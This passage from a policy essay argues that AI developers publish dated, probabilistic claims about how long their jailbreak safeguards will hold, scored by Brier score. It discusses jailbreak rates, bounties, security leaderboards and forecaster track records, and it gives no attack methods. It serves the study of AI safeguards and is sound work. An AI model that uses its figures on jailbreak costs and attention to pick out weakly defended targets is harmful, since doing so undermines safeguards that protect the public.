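The break rate is uncertain because four jailbreaks are a small sample. Four in 8,000 hours is consistent with a true average of one jailbreak every 780 to 7,300 hours or so, which puts the claim's probability anywhere from 60% to 91%. Averaging over the possible break rates gives 77% to 80%, depending on what the developer believed before the tests. If the developer rounds to the nearest 10%, it can still publish 80%.

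The two most doubtful assumptions are the constant break rate and the 4% figure. If the break rate rises as an attack goes on, which Topol calls "wear-out", a six-month claim would be too optimistic. The 4% is mostly judgment, and after a gap like Anthropic's, a developer would need to choose a much higher figure until it had checked every route.

### Scoring the claims

Once the end date has passed, anyone can compute the claim's Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 if the claim held and 0 if it failed. Lower scores are better. A claim stated with 80% probability scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it holds and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it fails.

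Suppose a developer makes ten claims at 80% and five hold. Its score is

(5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.34

A developer that always said 50% would score 0.25 without knowing anything about its safeguards, which is better than this developer's score. If eight of the ten claims had held, as 80% implies, it would have scored 0.16.

A developer gets its best expected Brier score by publishing the probability it believes. If it privately gives a claim a 60% chance of being true, it can expect a score of 0.24 if it publishes 60% and 0.28 if it publishes 80% (lower is better). A marketing department might accept that small penalty on a single claim, but the penalties build up over the years in a record that customers can read.

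A handful of results is weak evidence of whether a developer is calibrated. If a perfectly calibrated developer makes four claims at 80%, there is an 18% chance that two or more will fail. With ten claims, the chance of five or more failures is only about 3%, so that many would be reasonable grounds for suspicion. Smaller errors take much longer to detect. Suppose a developer's 80% claims really hold 70% of the time. A test with a four-in-five chance of detecting this, and a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a calibrated developer, needs about 110 claims. One developer making two claims a year would take 55 years to produce that many. Ten developers making four a year each would take under three years, and their combined results would show whether the industry as a whole was overconfident.

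Even that calculation assumes that the claims succeed or fail independently. A new automated attack could break several companies' safeguards in the same week, and those failures should then count as one surprise, not several. Publishing the dates and causes of failures would let readers see which ones were related.

The score also doesn't measure whether a claim was worth making. A developer could claim with 99% confidence that nobody will break its filter for under $5 in the next hour, and earn a nearly perfect score. Developers' scores are therefore comparable only when their claims cover the same harm, budget and period.

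### Objections to publishing lifetimes

A published probability could help attackers choose a target. If one company claims 80% and another 40%, a criminal would try the second. But FAR.AI already publishes what it costs to jailbreak named models, and attackers can learn much the same by trying several. The form also contains no prompts or methods. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* gives safety goals and reports whether Anthropic has met them. The public version leaves out some details that could help attackers, while Anthropic's staff, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust can read the full version. This division is workable, and a developer could similarly publish the probability and give the detailed evidence only to the judge. The objection is strongest when the developer knows of a weak route that it can't yet fix. It should then restrict that route before publishing, or tell only the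 regulator until it has.

Lawyers may worry that a failed claim would bring a lawsuit. California's good-faith exemption should cover an honest estimate of 80%, and recording the assumptions behind it, with their dates, would help show that the developer had reasonable grounds. No court has ruled on such an estimate, and a customer could still argue that the accompanying advertising amounted to a guarantee. Vague promises also carry legal risk, as California's suit against OpenAI shows.

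A more serious problem is that developers can word their claims narrowly. On Fable 5, the partner found no jailbreaks that worked for single-message hacking requests, while Hall reported at least 11 working jailbreaks. A developer free to choose its own wording would prefer to cite the zero. The remedy is for someone other than the developers to write a standard harm, budget and list of routes for each field, and for every developer to make at least that claim for each major release, though it could add narrower ones. Even standard wording would leave some discretion, for example over whether a bounty hunter's own estimate of their hours puts a jailbreak above or below $20,000.

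Another objection is that developers have too little data to make calibrated claims. Clymer and colleagues face the same difficulty, and still think that an uncertain model is usually more helpful than none. Scarce data is a reason to publish a probability closer to 50%, or a claim for one month instead of six. It doesn't justify calling a safeguard "robust", because developers need just as much knowledge to support that claim. But the critics are right that the first few numbers would be mostly judgment. A figure such as 83.4% would imply false precision, and readers would be wise to treat the early claims as practice.

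Finally, publishing the claim may attract attacks that break the safeguard sooner. Some hackers would treat "80% until June" as a challenge. In the Heron 2 calculation, doubling the attention lowers the probability that the safeguard holds to 67%. At the 530 hours a day that Anthropic's public challenge attracted, the probability would fall below 1%. A developer's estimate of *H* therefore has to include the attention its claim will attract. The increase may be small for a famous model, since hackers may attack it anyway. Pliny announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 within two days of its launch, without any such forecast. A little-known company could draw far more attention than usual, and might do better to give its figures to customers privately. Some of the extra attackers would also report what they found, which would speed up repairs.

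### Bounties, ratings and outside forecasts

A bounty gives a running estimate of how much a jailbreak costs. If a developer offers $20,000 for a universal jailbreak and nobody collects, that suggests finding one costs more than $20,000, since anyone who could do it for less would profit by claiming the bounty. But some people who could find one for less may not claim it, because they refuse to sign the secrecy agreement or can sell to criminals. Anthropic watches for signs of such sales. Clymer and colleagues go further and have their hypothetical developer buy jailbreaks on the black market whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay.

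A bounty can support a durability statement but can't replace one, because an unclaimed prize doesn't give a date or a probability. The developer of Heron 2 should offer at least $20,000, the cost limit in its claim, so that anyone who finds a jailbreak cheaply enough to disprove the claim has a financial reason to report it.

Outside ratings make it easier to compare companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that developers have usually compared a model's safeguards with those of its predecessor, which doesn't show how they compare with competitors' safeguards. Alongside its leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of attacks that a leading model should withstand. It includes only attacks that some developer already defends against, so a company that falls short can't argue that the task is impossible. Governments could require the standard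 when they buy AI systems. FAR.AI stresses that passing doesn't certify a model as secure. A pass also covers only the model as it was on the day of the test, and only attacks that attackers already know.

Other raters grade documents instead of testing models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer 50% for its evidence that its safety processes would meet their own thresholds, because the developer described its tests in general terms and only as tests it might run. Such grades can push companies to publish more, but a company with a well-written framework may still have a weak classifier.

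Independent forecasters have less reason to overstate how well a product works, but their record on AI and biology is mixed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks needed to reconstruct a virus. Some novices could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others could use only the internet. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would complete all three main tasks, but 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. The median forecast was 16% among superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, and 40% among virologists. The groups were small, but the result suggests that a company shouldn't rely only on specialists in the dangerous subject to estimate its probabilities.

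Forecasters have also made the opposite mistake. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants expected AI to take until after 2030 to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. People who overestimate how much AI helps novices and underestimate how fast it improves could be wrong about a safeguard in either direction.

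The same study comes close to estimating how much AI safeguards reduce risk. The median expert put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, and at 0.4% if society also adopted protective measures. Those measures combined safeguards against jailbreaks with legal checks on companies that sell synthetic DNA, so the study doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the AI safeguards. It also doesn't estimate how long the measures would last, since it asked what would happen with them in place.

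Forecasters could answer that question directly if developers published statements like the one for Heron 2. They would lack the company's logs, but they could read its assumptions and give their own probability for the same event. If the developer said 80% and a panel with a good record said 55%, a hospital choosing a model would know to ask why the estimates differed. The forecasting should not involve betting money, because a skilled hacker could bet that the safeguard would fail and then break it.
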